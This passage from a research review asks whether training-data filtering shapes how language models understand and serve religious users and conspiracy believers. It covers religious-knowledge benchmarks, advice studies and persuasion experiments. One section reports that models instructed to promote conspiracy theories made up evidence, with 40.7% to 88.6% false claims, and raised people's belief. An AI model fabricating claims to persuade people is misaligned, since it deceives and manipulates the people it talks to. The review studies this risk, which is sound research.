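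Fan and colleagues found that the reversal in FineWeb-Edu's effect weakened after fine-tuning but did not disappear. Across nine mixtures of training text, the correlation between a model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning averaged roughly 0.5 for smaller models and 0.6 for larger ones. They tested reasoning and language, not opinions.

Restoring a model's missing knowledge may be harder than changing its opinions. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still knew less about the subject than the unfiltered model. But when the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. A community whose text is missing from the training data might therefore gain more from a chatbot that can look up the community's writings than from a modest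 amount of extra training.

Post-training can also depend on what a model has already learned, as it did with toxicity in Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment. Telling a model to be respectful towards Pentecostals may work better if it has been trained on enough of their writing to learn what they find respectful. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers consider people's values at every stage of training, not only in post-training. The recommendation is consistent with these results.

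### The experiment that would test the whole chain

To test whether having less text from a group makes a model understand it less, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without that group's text. *Deep Ignorance* provides most of the design, but its blocklist filters text by subject. A list of religious words would remove both a believer's prayer and an atheist's criticism of it. Researchers would also need to separate text by author, perhaps using website owners' descriptions of themselves, as *AboutMe* did.

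They could then train models on four versions of one corpus:

- the complete corpus
- the corpus without pages by members of the community
- the corpus without pages by outsiders about the community
- the corpus without randomly chosen pages of similar length and format

In the last three versions, researchers would replace the removed pages with others so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens. Removing random pages would show how much of any loss comes from the community's text in particular. Comparing the model trained without members' pages to the one trained without outsiders' pages would show whether a model learns something from writing *by* believers that it does not learn from writing *about* them.

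The tests should cover language as well as facts. Researchers could measure perplexity on unseen sermons or forum posts, compare the models' survey answers with those of real members, and ask members to judge how well each model explains their beliefs. They would have to write the factual questions carefully. On the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team had to drop questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

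Every model would then go through the same post-training and take the tests again. The share of the loss that survives would be

(complete − reduced, after post-training) / (complete − reduced, before post-training)

If removing members' pages lowered a model's score by 10 points before post-training and by 4 points afterwards, 40% of the loss would remain. If almost none remained, filtering would hardly matter to users, whatever its effect on the pretrained model. Repeating the post-training with raters from the community would show how much post-training alone can improve the model's understanding of the group.

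Removing all of a community's pages would give an upper limit on the effect of filtering, because real filters keep some of them. To measure an actual filter's effect, researchers could compare a model trained on the pages it keeps with one trained on those pages plus the community's rejected pages.

A small version would need little computing time. Li, Chen and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 graphics processors, or at most 192 processor-hours, so three runs on each of the four corpora would take at most about 2,300 processor-hours. Fan and colleagues' reversal is a good reason to repeat the work with larger models, which would take most of the computing time.

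## How well do current models understand and serve religious users?

The best models answer over 90% of multiple-choice questions about Islam correctly. But models rarely mention religion when the user hasn't, and their advice often conflicts with a believer's faith unless the prompt names it. Knowing a tradition, raising it when relevant and giving advice that respects it are separate abilities. No study has traced the weak results to filtered training data. The tests cover models released by the summer of 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

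### Knowing a tradition

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 Arabic multiple-choice questions about the Quran, hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) and Islamic law. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Overall | Quran | Hadith | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.8% | 99.3% | 93.0% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5 | 89.9% | 98.0% | 88.2% | 83.5% |
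| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.0% | 94.6% | 90.8% | 72.7% |
| Fanar-Sadiq (Arabic, looks up sources) | 81.6% | 94.4% | 72.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.7% | 56.3% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| Jais-2-70B (Arabic) | 63.4% | 48.1% | 77.8% | 64.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.8% | 32.4% | 41.6% | 45.2% |

This test relies heavily on exact recall. More than half of the Quran questions give a chapter and verse number and ask for the verse. The hand-picked religious texts in Jais 2's training data very probably included the Quran, yet the model got fewer than half of the Quran questions right. A model can therefore fail such questions even when its training data included the text. Other questions are easier than they look, because the "fabricated" hadith that models had to spot were lines of Arabic poetry.

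Scores were much lower when models had to write answers about Islamic law. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) draws 718 test items from 38 legal texts of seven schools, three of them Shia. The best of nine models gave correct answers 67.65% of the time and invented or misstated something 21.25% of the time. Models did worst when a task needed exact wording, such as listing the conditions of a contract. Six of the nine accepted more than 40% of the false premises planted in questions, and the worst accepted 86%.

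*Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested models on rulings from the four main Sunni schools and found every model less accurate in Arabic than in English. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, the most accurate model there, GPT-4o, scored 46% in English and 28% in Arabic. Gemini made few errors because it declined to answer about 90% of the time. A Muslim who acts on the answers might well prefer a refusal to a confident wrong answer.

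A model can also answer accurately and still favor one school within a religion. Abdelaal and colleagues gave models 800 questions, each with four correct answers, one from each Sunni school. Gemini 3 Flash chose each school's answer about equally often, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. A follower of the Maliki school could get a ruling that is valid for other Muslims but isn't what their own school teaches.

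The size of these preferences is uncertain because the paper's statistics are inconsistent. It reports that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference remained significant after correcting for 26 tests, with a chi-squared value of 16. But a share of 35.6% on 800 questions would give GPT-5.1 a value of at least 48, which is far stronger evidence of a preference.

### Mentioning religion unasked

In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested whether models bring up religion when answering everyday ethical questions that don't mention it. The 150 questions, which make up the AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark, cover matters such as grief, forgiveness, addiction and how to save a marriage after infidelity. Of these, 109 came from real conversations with ChatGPT and the rest from religious partners, including 26 from Latter-day Saint materials.

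The team put each question once to 27 models and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check each answer for any reference, even a passing one, to religious ideas, practices or leaders. On average, about 8% of a model's answers mentioned religion. Most models were close to that figure, but Grok 4.20's rate was noticeably higher.

For comparison, 1,125 Americans rated whether they would expect an answer to mention religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Ratings averaged around 3, or "maybe", in every category. People who were more religious gave higher ratings, but non-religious people also thought religion moderately relevant. Across the original pool of 343 questions, the correlation between people's expectations and how often models mentioned religion was only 0.257, so expectations accounted for about 7% of the variation.

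The gap between people's expectations and the models' answers has no exact size, because a person's "maybe" and a model's failure to mention religion are different kinds of measurement. For a question from someone who had made many mistakes in the past year, people's expectations scored 0.63 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1, and the models scored 0.04. An answer from GPT-5.4 suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others, but Wingate and colleagues list it as containing no religion. Their judge may therefore have been stricter than their rule that any religious leader counts.

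The 8% figure also doesn't describe ordinary use of chatbots. The team first used language models to pick out questions that probably couldn't be answered well without drawing on religion or spirituality, then kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people and models. Each question had only about 33 human ratings, so some were probably included partly by chance, and the gap would shrink if new people rated them.

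The survey's wording is a more serious problem. It asked what people would expect in a conversation "between two ordinary people" and never mentioned a chatbot. Someone may expect a neighbour to mention God without wanting a chatbot to do so.

The paper contradicts itself about where the gap is widest. Its abstract and discussion report that models mention religion least in practical matters such as grief, romance and emotional struggles, and most in abstract ones such as death and truth. The results section reports relatively high scores for grief and happiness and low ones for ethics and the meaning of life. The categories differ somewhat, but that does not explain why grief ranks near the bottom in one account and near the top in the other. Until the team resolves this discrepancy, the claim that models neglect religion most in practical matters is weakly supported.

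### Advice about changing religion

When a user brings up religion, models favour some faiths over others. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*. In each prompt, a user who had belonged to one religion all their life said they felt drawn to another and asked for the model's thoughts. The team used 14 religious categories, including atheists and agnostics, and tested every model on all 182 ordered pairs.

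GPT 5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). For each religion, the researchers then calculated

preference = average score for joining − average score for leaving

If answers about joining a religion averaged 4.8 and answers about leaving it averaged 3.9, that religion's preference would be +0.9. A model that encouraged every change equally would give every religion a preference of 0.

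Averaged over all the models, preference was highest for Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs and lowest for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. The odds that a model would encourage leaving a group were 1.58 times as high for Jehovah's Witnesses as for Catholics, and 2.03 times as high for atheists. The odds that it would encourage joining were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and 17% lower for atheists.

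The models behind these averages often disagreed. Over three quarters of them agreed on the direction for only five of the 14 categories. Buddhism averages near neutral because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it, while Grok 4.20, GPT 5.4 and others strongly disfavoured it. Grok 4.20 was the most uneven model. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change, while the other companies' models tended to encourage it.

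Uneven advice about religions is not necessarily prejudiced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user against joining the Jehovah's Witnesses because former members report serious psychological harm from leaving and because the group has a history of failed prophecies. Such warnings may be accurate and useful. A fair test would check whether models also warn about comparable harm in religions they treat more favourably. Israelsen and colleagues measured only how uneven the advice was and explicitly leave open how much of the unevenness is bias.

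Six people checked the judge on 28 answers and agreed closely with it (0.90, where 1 is perfect). The sample had equal numbers of answers at each of the seven scores, which makes agreement look higher than it would on typical answers, where most scores fall near the middle. The judge differed from people by 0.8 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, and the paper contradicts itself about whether the judge or the people found those answers more encouraging. An error that large could change how Gemini appears to treat a religion.

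### Advice that fits the user's faith

*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tests whether a model's advice helps Muslims live by their religion. Its 140 dilemmas are based on *Riyāḍ al-Ṣāliḥīn*, a 13th-century collection of Quranic verses and hadith about conduct. In a typical dilemma, a user wants help writing a message to tell their team what a credit-stealing coworker is really like. The user doesn't ask about Islam, but the relevant chapter of the collection forbids backbiting.

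The researchers ran each dilemma in three versions. The first did not state the user's faith, the second identified the user as a practising Muslim, and the third also included a one-page guide to good companionship. After the first answer, the user pushed back in one of six ways, for example by insisting, flattering the model or asking it to leave religion out. Two judge models scored the advice by the tradition's standards, from −1 (harmful) to +1 (excellent).

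Ansari, an assistant built for Muslims, scored +0.48 after pressure when the user's faith was not in the prompt. GPT-5.5 scored +0.28, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.23, and the other five systems scored between −0.18 and −0.48. With the guide, every system reached at least +0.56 except Qwen3-235B, which reached +0.12. On dilemmas with no Islamic content, general models cited scripture in 0% to 4% of first answers when the user's faith was not in the prompt, and in 64% to 98% when it was.

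*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen et al., 2026) extends the method to seven more traditions, one of them secular philosophy. Its 555 dilemmas include the 140 from *JaleesBench*, so the two tests are not independent evidence about Islam. The team ran five models through every combination of prompt and pressure, producing 49,950 conversations. For each dilemma, they gave the judges passages from the tradition's texts and the direction that faithful advice should take. The table shows average scores after pressure.

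| Tradition | Dilemmas | Faith unstated | Faith stated | With a guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhism | 52 | +0.49 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Secular philosophy | 49 | +0.48 | +0.58 | +0.84 |
| Taoism | 48 | +0.38 | +0.64 | +0.87 |
| Judaism | 48 | +0.17 | +0.45 | +0.77 |
| Eastern Christianity | 106 | +0.09 | +0.62 | +0.91 |
| Protestantism | 36 | +0.05 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| Roman Catholicism | 76 | −0.02 | +0.36 | +0.74 |
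| Sunni Islam | 140 | −0.05 | +0.45 | +0.68 |

Sunni Muslims and Catholics fare worst when the prompt does not state their faith, though 36 dilemmas are too few to distinguish their results from those of Protestants. When the prompt does state it, Catholics fare worst. Some of these differences may come from the tests, since each tradition has its own dilemmas and standard. The researchers suggest that the Sunni and Catholic dilemmas more often call for a firm ruling, which models avoid giving, but they can't exclude the possibility that judges had stricter instructions for those two traditions.

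In one dilemma, a new employee planned to pray alone at his desk because a weekly client call clashed with Friday congregational prayer. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, correctly explained that attending is a separate obligation, but then presented it as a choice by telling him that only he could decide whether to put it off. One judge scored this response −1 and the other −0.5.

Differences between models were larger than differences between faiths. The last column shows how much the score changed from the first answer to the reply after the user pushed back, in conversations where the faith was stated.

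| Model | Faith unstated | Faith stated | With a guide | Change under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.95 | −0.05 |
| Inkling | +0.48 | +0.79 | +0.95 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.88 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.91 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | +0.37 | −0.48 |

Stating the faith roughly doubled the share of correct first answers, but models backed down from 17% of those answers when the user pushed back, most often when the user insisted. With the guide, the three best models almost never backed down.

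It is debatable whether every retreat under pressure is a failure. A Catholic user, acting as his dying father's medical proxy, had until Friday to decide about assisted dying. GPT-5.6 Terra first explained the Church's opposition and recommended palliative care and a priest, which scored +1. The user then asked it to set the faith aside and advise him only as a proxy. It did so, carefully listing checks on his father's capacity and freedom from coercion, and its score dropped to −1. Someone who believes that users should decide which values apply would score that reply much higher.

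Kadous and colleagues judge advice by the tradition's texts rather than the user's version of the faith. A Catholic who rejects part of the Catechism might therefore prefer an answer that scores badly. None of these studies asked believers to rate advice they had received for themselves, so the scores measure agreement with religious authorities more directly than how well a model serves a user.

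This problem was especially clear with Protestants. The team first used one guide for 100 dilemmas from six denominational families. Scores ranged from +0.79 for Lutherans to +0.32 for Methodists, so the test was measuring which denomination the guide resembled, and the team discarded it. They then had a model answer 50 new questions using the texts of seven Protestant traditions. The answers gave the same practical advice across traditions on 39 of the questions (78%). The team dropped three of these, leaving the 36 in the table, which omit most of what divides Protestants.

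### Openly Christian questions

Models score much better when the question is already about religion. In *When AI Is Your Pastor*, Chao (2026) tested 14 models on 120 Christian scenarios, with additional versions that reworded the question or added pressure. Three judge models scored the responses out of 100 on theological quality, accurate sourcing, respect for the user's stated preferences, fair treatment of disagreements and referral to human help. Without special instructions, the models averaged 87.2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 92.3, followed by GPT-5.4 at 91.8, and Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest at 73.5.

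The scenarios follow a Protestant scheme that separates core beliefs from matters on which churches differ. Under the guidance in the table, models should respect that distinction, cite sources only when they can support them, and refer people to human help when necessary.

| Kind of question | No guidance | With guidance | Guidance plus comparison of perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core doctrine, such as the Trinity | 84.5 | 88.0 | 84.8 |
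| Disputes between churches, such as infant baptism | 88.7 | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| Less certain matters, such as the end times | 90.1 | 91.7 | 91.0 |
| Pastoral problems, such as abuse or grief | 85.7 | 92.3 | 88.6 |

Guidance helped most with pastoral problems, largely because models referred people to human help more reliably. Also asking models to compare perspectives made their answers worse on every type of question, most of all on core doctrine and pastoral problems. For example, a person in danger at home needs to hear how to get safe before hearing how churches differ on marriage.

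The scores are probably too high. Chao had GPT-5.4 play reviewers from five Christian traditions, and these simulated reviewers scored answers about 9 points lower than the judges on average. Their scores were 6.5 points lower for unguided answers and 9.0 points lower for guided ones. If that 2.5-point difference held for all scenarios, the overall gain from guidance would fall from 4.0 points to about 1.5. Simulated reviewers are also a weak substitute for qualified human reviewers, who had not yet checked the scores.

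The Protestant scheme also affects what counts as a good answer. For instance, it treats the sacraments as secondary, which Catholics and Orthodox Christians don't. Chao adjusts the scoring for questions about those churches but gives no separate results for each denomination, so the test can't show which Christians models serve worst.

### Who writes and marks the tests

Language models marked nearly all of these answers, and religious organisations or researchers with religious aims designed much of the work.

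| Study | Judges | Human checks | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingate and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None reported for the judge | Four universities with religious ties and the B. H. Roberts Foundation |
| Israelsen and colleagues | GPT 5.4 | Six people rated 28 answers | Brigham Young University and the B. H. Roberts Foundation |
| Kadous and Olsen | Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No formal review by scholars yet | iaser.ai and the Faith Family Technology Network |
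| Kadous and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Team members audited samples from three of eight traditions | The same two groups, with university and other partners |
| Chao | One model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | None yet | Fide AI, a faith-based evaluation institute |

Using more than one judge is a limited safeguard, because judges can share blind spots. In *JaleesBench*, the two judges chose the same score on a five-point scale 66% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher scores to all eight systems. In *FaithfulBench*, the judges agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.83, and ranked the five models in the same order without a guide. One of those judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also among the models tested, but it scored its own advice only 0.03 points higher than the other judge did. The rankings therefore look fairly reliable. But both judges followed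 the same instructions for each dilemma, so their agreement doesn't show that the instructions were right.

The studies also share researchers and funding. Researchers at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, led both the omission study and the conversion study. The consortium behind that work helped fund *FaithfulBench*. Kadous and Olsen report that a change they tested in Ansari is due for deployment, so they may have had a stake in the assistant they ranked first.

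These ties don't make the results false, and several of the teams have published their questions or transcripts for others to check. Writing good tests of this kind also requires religious expertise. The test makers' values probably matter most in the choice of questions and standards, such as the decision to count a missing religious reference as an omission. A secular team could repeat the omission study using randomly chosen questions and a survey about chatbots.

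Small traditions get little attention in these studies. *FaithfulBench* has no Hindu, Sikh, Shia, Latter-day Saint or Jehovah's Witness dilemmas, and *IslamicMMLU* covers only Sunni Islam. The conversion study includes several small faiths, but in its main experiment each model answered only 13 prompts about joining each faith and 13 about leaving it. Models discouraged people from joining Jehovah's Witnesses more than almost any other group, but no study here tests the everyday advice Witnesses get. None of the studies covers Indigenous religions or occult beliefs.

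### Should an assistant mention religion unasked?

Wingate and colleagues argue that leaving religion out isn't neutral. Between 75% and 80% of people worldwide identify with a religion, and many turn to it when someone dies or a marriage fails. An assistant that suggests a therapist, a friend or a coach but never a priest or an imam leaves out help that these users may already have. Kadous and colleagues add that models' usual advice reflects values such as personal autonomy, firm boundaries and relief from guilt. A believer may not notice that the advice treats a vow as renegotiable.

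However, a user who wants a religious answer can ask for one, and a single line stating the user's faith greatly improved the advice in *FaithfulBench*. Unrequested religious content can feel like preaching, and Wingate and colleagues consider this worry reasonable. An assistant that volunteered it would also have to choose a religion or list several, and the conversion study gives little reason to expect it to treat religions evenly. A suggestion to see a pastor could be painful for someone who has left a controlling religious group. Chao warns that spiritual language can also help keep a person in a dangerous home.

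Whether a model should mention religion depends on the question. Asked in the AllFaith benchmark how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 answered about 13.8 billion years, and Wingate and colleagues criticise the answer for not mentioning creation narratives. Most people who ask that question probably want the number. Someone who asks how to comfort a bereaved mother is more likely to benefit from a mention of clergy or prayer, which takes only a few words and is easy to ignore.

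Wingate and colleagues propose that models mention religion as one possible path or ask whether the user wants a religious perspective. This would address much of the complaint that models omit religion, but it would not meet the standard in *FaithfulBench*, where presenting a religious duty as optional can earn a negative score. A model must know the user's faith to state such a duty as binding. Asking seems better than guessing from a name or country, because a wrong guess could offend the user or lead the model to apply another faith's rules.

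### Does filtered training data explain the results?

None of these studies compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered text, so none can show whether filters caused the results. Their explanations are mostly guesses:

- Abdelaal and colleagues think preferences between Islamic schools probably reflect training data. They suggest that Arabic models lean towards the Hanafi school because of text from the Gulf, an odd explanation given that the Hanbali and Maliki schools are more prominent there.
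- Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that training data lacked enough Islamic law, because adding worked examples to the prompt improved only two of nine models by more than 1%. But the texts could also have been in the data without the models memorising them, or missing from the web before any filter ran.
- Wingate and colleagues leave the cause open. They suggest that safety policies and tuning may favour secular advice, and that posts from X may explain Grok's greater readiness to mention religion.
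- Israelsen and colleagues suspect post-training, because models from different companies favour different religions. Those companies also use different pretraining data, so the differences can't separate the two causes.
- Kadous and colleagues think models absorb the habits of secular counselling from their training text and that tuning reinforces them. They base this on reading a sample of bad answers, not on an experiment.

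Adding one line to the prompt that stated the user's faith raised the score for Eastern Christianity from +0.09 to +0.62. This could hardly have happened if filters had removed what models need to know about that tradition, so it is evidence against the simplest version of the filtering explanation. Kadous and Olsen are certain that their main Islamic source was in every model's training data because it is so widely available online. This reasoning applies to large, well-documented traditions and is only weak evidence about small ones.

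In a follow-up experiment, Kadous and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to give faithful advice without seeing the guide. On the AllFaith questions, the share of its answers with meaningful religious content rose from 1% to 30%. The extra training changed the model's behaviour without the need to pretrain it again on less filtered text.

Filters could still affect what a model does by default. If they remove believers' advice to one another more often than articles by therapists, a model might know a religion well but still answer like a therapist unless someone mentions the religion. Researchers could test this by training one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then comparing them on *FaithfulBench*. If filtering only changes the default, the model trained on filtered text should score lower only when the prompt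 doesn't state the user's faith. If filtering removes knowledge, that model should score lower even when the prompt states it.

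## Can models persuade religious people and conspiracy believers?

Models can persuade many conspiracy believers to doubt a theory and people who are unsure about a theory to believe it. There is much less evidence about religious audiences, and most of it concerns messages from people, not models.

Filtering might make models less persuasive to members of some communities than to other people. A model trained on little of a community's own writing may have little information about which arguments its members find convincing, which authorities they trust or what words they use. It could answer objections that nobody in the community raises, or quote experts whom members distrust.

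### Talking believers out of a theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into a short statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. In the first of two studies, 60% of the believers then had a three-round conversation in which the model argued against the theory. The rest served as a control group and chatted with the model about a neutral topic.

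Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the control group. In the first group, 27.4% of participants ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second study the difference was 12.3 points. The effect in the first study had not measurably faded when the researchers contacted participants again after 10 days and after two months. The conversations also reduced belief among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, though by less (5.8 points).

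These figures may change slightly. In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper, which it had published. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public data. Corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still show a drop in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

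Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19, and those who knew they were talking to an AI lost 7.9 points more belief than a control group. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) also tested beliefs that most experts reject but that involve no conspiracy, such as pseudoscience. Belief in these fell by 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories. The experiment had no control conversation, but control groups in similar experiments hardly changed their minds. Many alternative-belief communities may be closer to the non-conspiracy group, since a person can trust a homeopathic remedy without suspecting a plot.

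Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, studied theories with deep ties to religious and ethnic identity. The experiment involved 1,224 American believers, according to Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*. Conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced their belief and improved attitudes towards Jews among participants who initially viewed them unfavourably. Factual arguments can therefore weaken some beliefs connected with identity, although a prejudice about another group is very different from a person's own faith.

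### Arguing for a theory

The same method can spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. Except where noted in the table, the instructions allowed the model to make up evidence.

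| Model | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

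The standard GPT-4o was not clearly more persuasive when rebutting conspiracy theories than when promoting them. Telling it to be accurate reduced its ability to promote theories by roughly two thirds and left its ability to rebut them almost unchanged. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points. A second conversation that corrected the false claims also brought belief below its starting level.

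We can learn little from these results about whether conspiracy writing survives filtering, because a model that can make up most of its evidence doesn't need to have been trained on what believers write. GPT-5.2's reluctance doesn't suggest that its training text lacked conspiracy theories either, since safeguards added after pretraining could easily produce the same behaviour. Because every participant was unsure at the start, the studies also can't show whether a model could strengthen a committed believer's views.

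### How much does the model need to know beforehand?

The success of these conversations is evidence against a simple version of the filtering hypothesis, in which a model cannot persuade people whose writing is scarce in its training data. Conspiracy believers are thought to be among the hardest people to persuade, yet an ordinary commercial model changed many of their minds within minutes.

But the experiments made the task easier than it might be elsewhere. The model received each participant's own reasons at the start, so it didn't have to know them already. Many of the theories are also famous. Ballot and colleagues note that the assassination of John F. Kennedy was the most common topic in the 2024 experiment, at about 15% of conversations. A model can learn what people believe about the assassination from newspapers, histories and debunking sites, even if a filter has removed every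 believer's forum post. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its filters for anyone to know whether they removed such posts.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with a language model could weaken belief in theories too new for its pretraining to have covered. One experiment ran 3 to 11 days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and another ran 6 to 8 days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations lowered belief by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second compared with an unrelated chat, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with a list of the known facts.

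When hardly anything was known about Trump's attacker, the model used less evidence and argument than in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution, asked questions and pointed people to credible sources. General conversational skill can evidently make up for some missing knowledge. The effects were about half as large as in the 2024 experiment, as one would expect if knowledge also matters. But the participants, models and events differed too, so missing knowledge may not be the reason.

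The evidence on longer-term effects was mixed. Two months after the first experiment, people who had discussed the theories had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt on Trump would stay hidden. The conversations about Kirk had no measurable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a Latter-day Saint church in Michigan.

Other research better supports the idea that details matter. In an analysis of data from 28,000 people, described by PsyPost, rebuttals of a theory's specific dates, timelines and numbers tended to work better than general appeals for scepticism. A weaker version of the hypothesis therefore remains plausible, in which models can persuade members of a poorly represented community but would persuade them more if they were trained on more of its writing.

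### Can a model state a group's views?

A model that understands a community should be able to state its views in a way that members accept. The conspiracy experiments include an easy version of this test, because participants checked the model's restatement of their belief before the conversation began. Boissin and colleagues excluded 51 people from their conspiracy group who rated the restatement as inaccurate and kept 506. Most believers therefore accepted the restatement, but the model was paraphrasing what they had just written, which takes much less knowledge of a community than explaining its beliefs unaided.

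In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' first study, participants rated the strength of models' arguments for conspiracy theories at an average of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for arguments against them. However, over a quarter of the claims made for the theories were false. The participants were also undecided, so the arguments that impressed them may not be ones that a believer would recognise.

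Santurkar and colleagues' survey experiment came closer to testing religious groups. Models that answered as a Protestant matched Protestants' real answers fairly well, but choosing the right survey option doesn't show that a model can give a Protestant's reasons for it. In a harder test, members of a group would judge explanations of a belief, some written by a model and some by other members, without knowing who wrote which. If filtering matters, a model trained without members' writing should do worse on this test than on factual questions.

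### Facts, personalisation and shared identity

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults who discussed political issues with models that were trying to persuade them. The table shows how many percentage points various changes to a model or its instructions added to its effect. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points.

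| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, apparently differing only in post-training | +3.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | +1.6 |
| Personalisation | +0.4 |

Personalisation meant giving the model information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and reasons, or training it on such information. No method added more than 1 point. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The claims didn't have to be true. When the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

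Tailoring also added little in smaller experiments. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had a model discuss the 2020 election with Republicans who believed it was fraudulent. Arguments that appealed to their values did no better than arguments based on information. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Just the facts*, an experiment on conspiracy beliefs with 1,297 people, the persuasive effect persisted through most of the changes researchers made to the conversations.

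This counts against the part of the hypothesis about vocabulary and style. If speaking to people's values adds so little, knowing how a congregation talks may not add much either. But the importance of facts supports the part about arguments and authorities. For a Pentecostal who is unsure about a vaccine, the most useful fact might be what leaders of her own church have said about it, and a model can't use a statement it has never been given. The experiments don't test this, because their topics, British politics and American elections, are covered by plenty of text online.

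A model's uneven knowledge could also make its persuasion uneven. Nature Asia (2025) quotes two commentators, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that political persuasion by AI "can exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". They were discussing experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots changed how voters rated candidates. Smithsonian Magazine reports shifts of about 10 points in Canada and Poland but only a little over 2 in the United States. If persuasion depended mainly on the amount of training text, the effect should have been weaker in Poland than in the United States, since far less text is online in Polish than in English. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because voters there had firmer opinions.

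Persuasion can also depend on who people think they are talking to. Boissin and colleagues found that it made no difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or an expert. But in a study by Ballot and colleagues, belief fell 13.8 points more than in the control group when participants were told they were talking to a person, and 7.9 points more when they knew it was an AI. People who thought their partner was human found it more neutral, which seems to account for much of the difference. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a related finding from conversations about economic misconceptions.

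In the 2024 conspiracy experiment, people with more trust in AI and in institutions changed their minds more. A community that distrusts both might be hard for a model to persuade even if the model was trained on a lot of that community's writing. Researchers who find a weaker effect in such a community would need to rule out distrust as the explanation before blaming quality filters.

### Religious audiences

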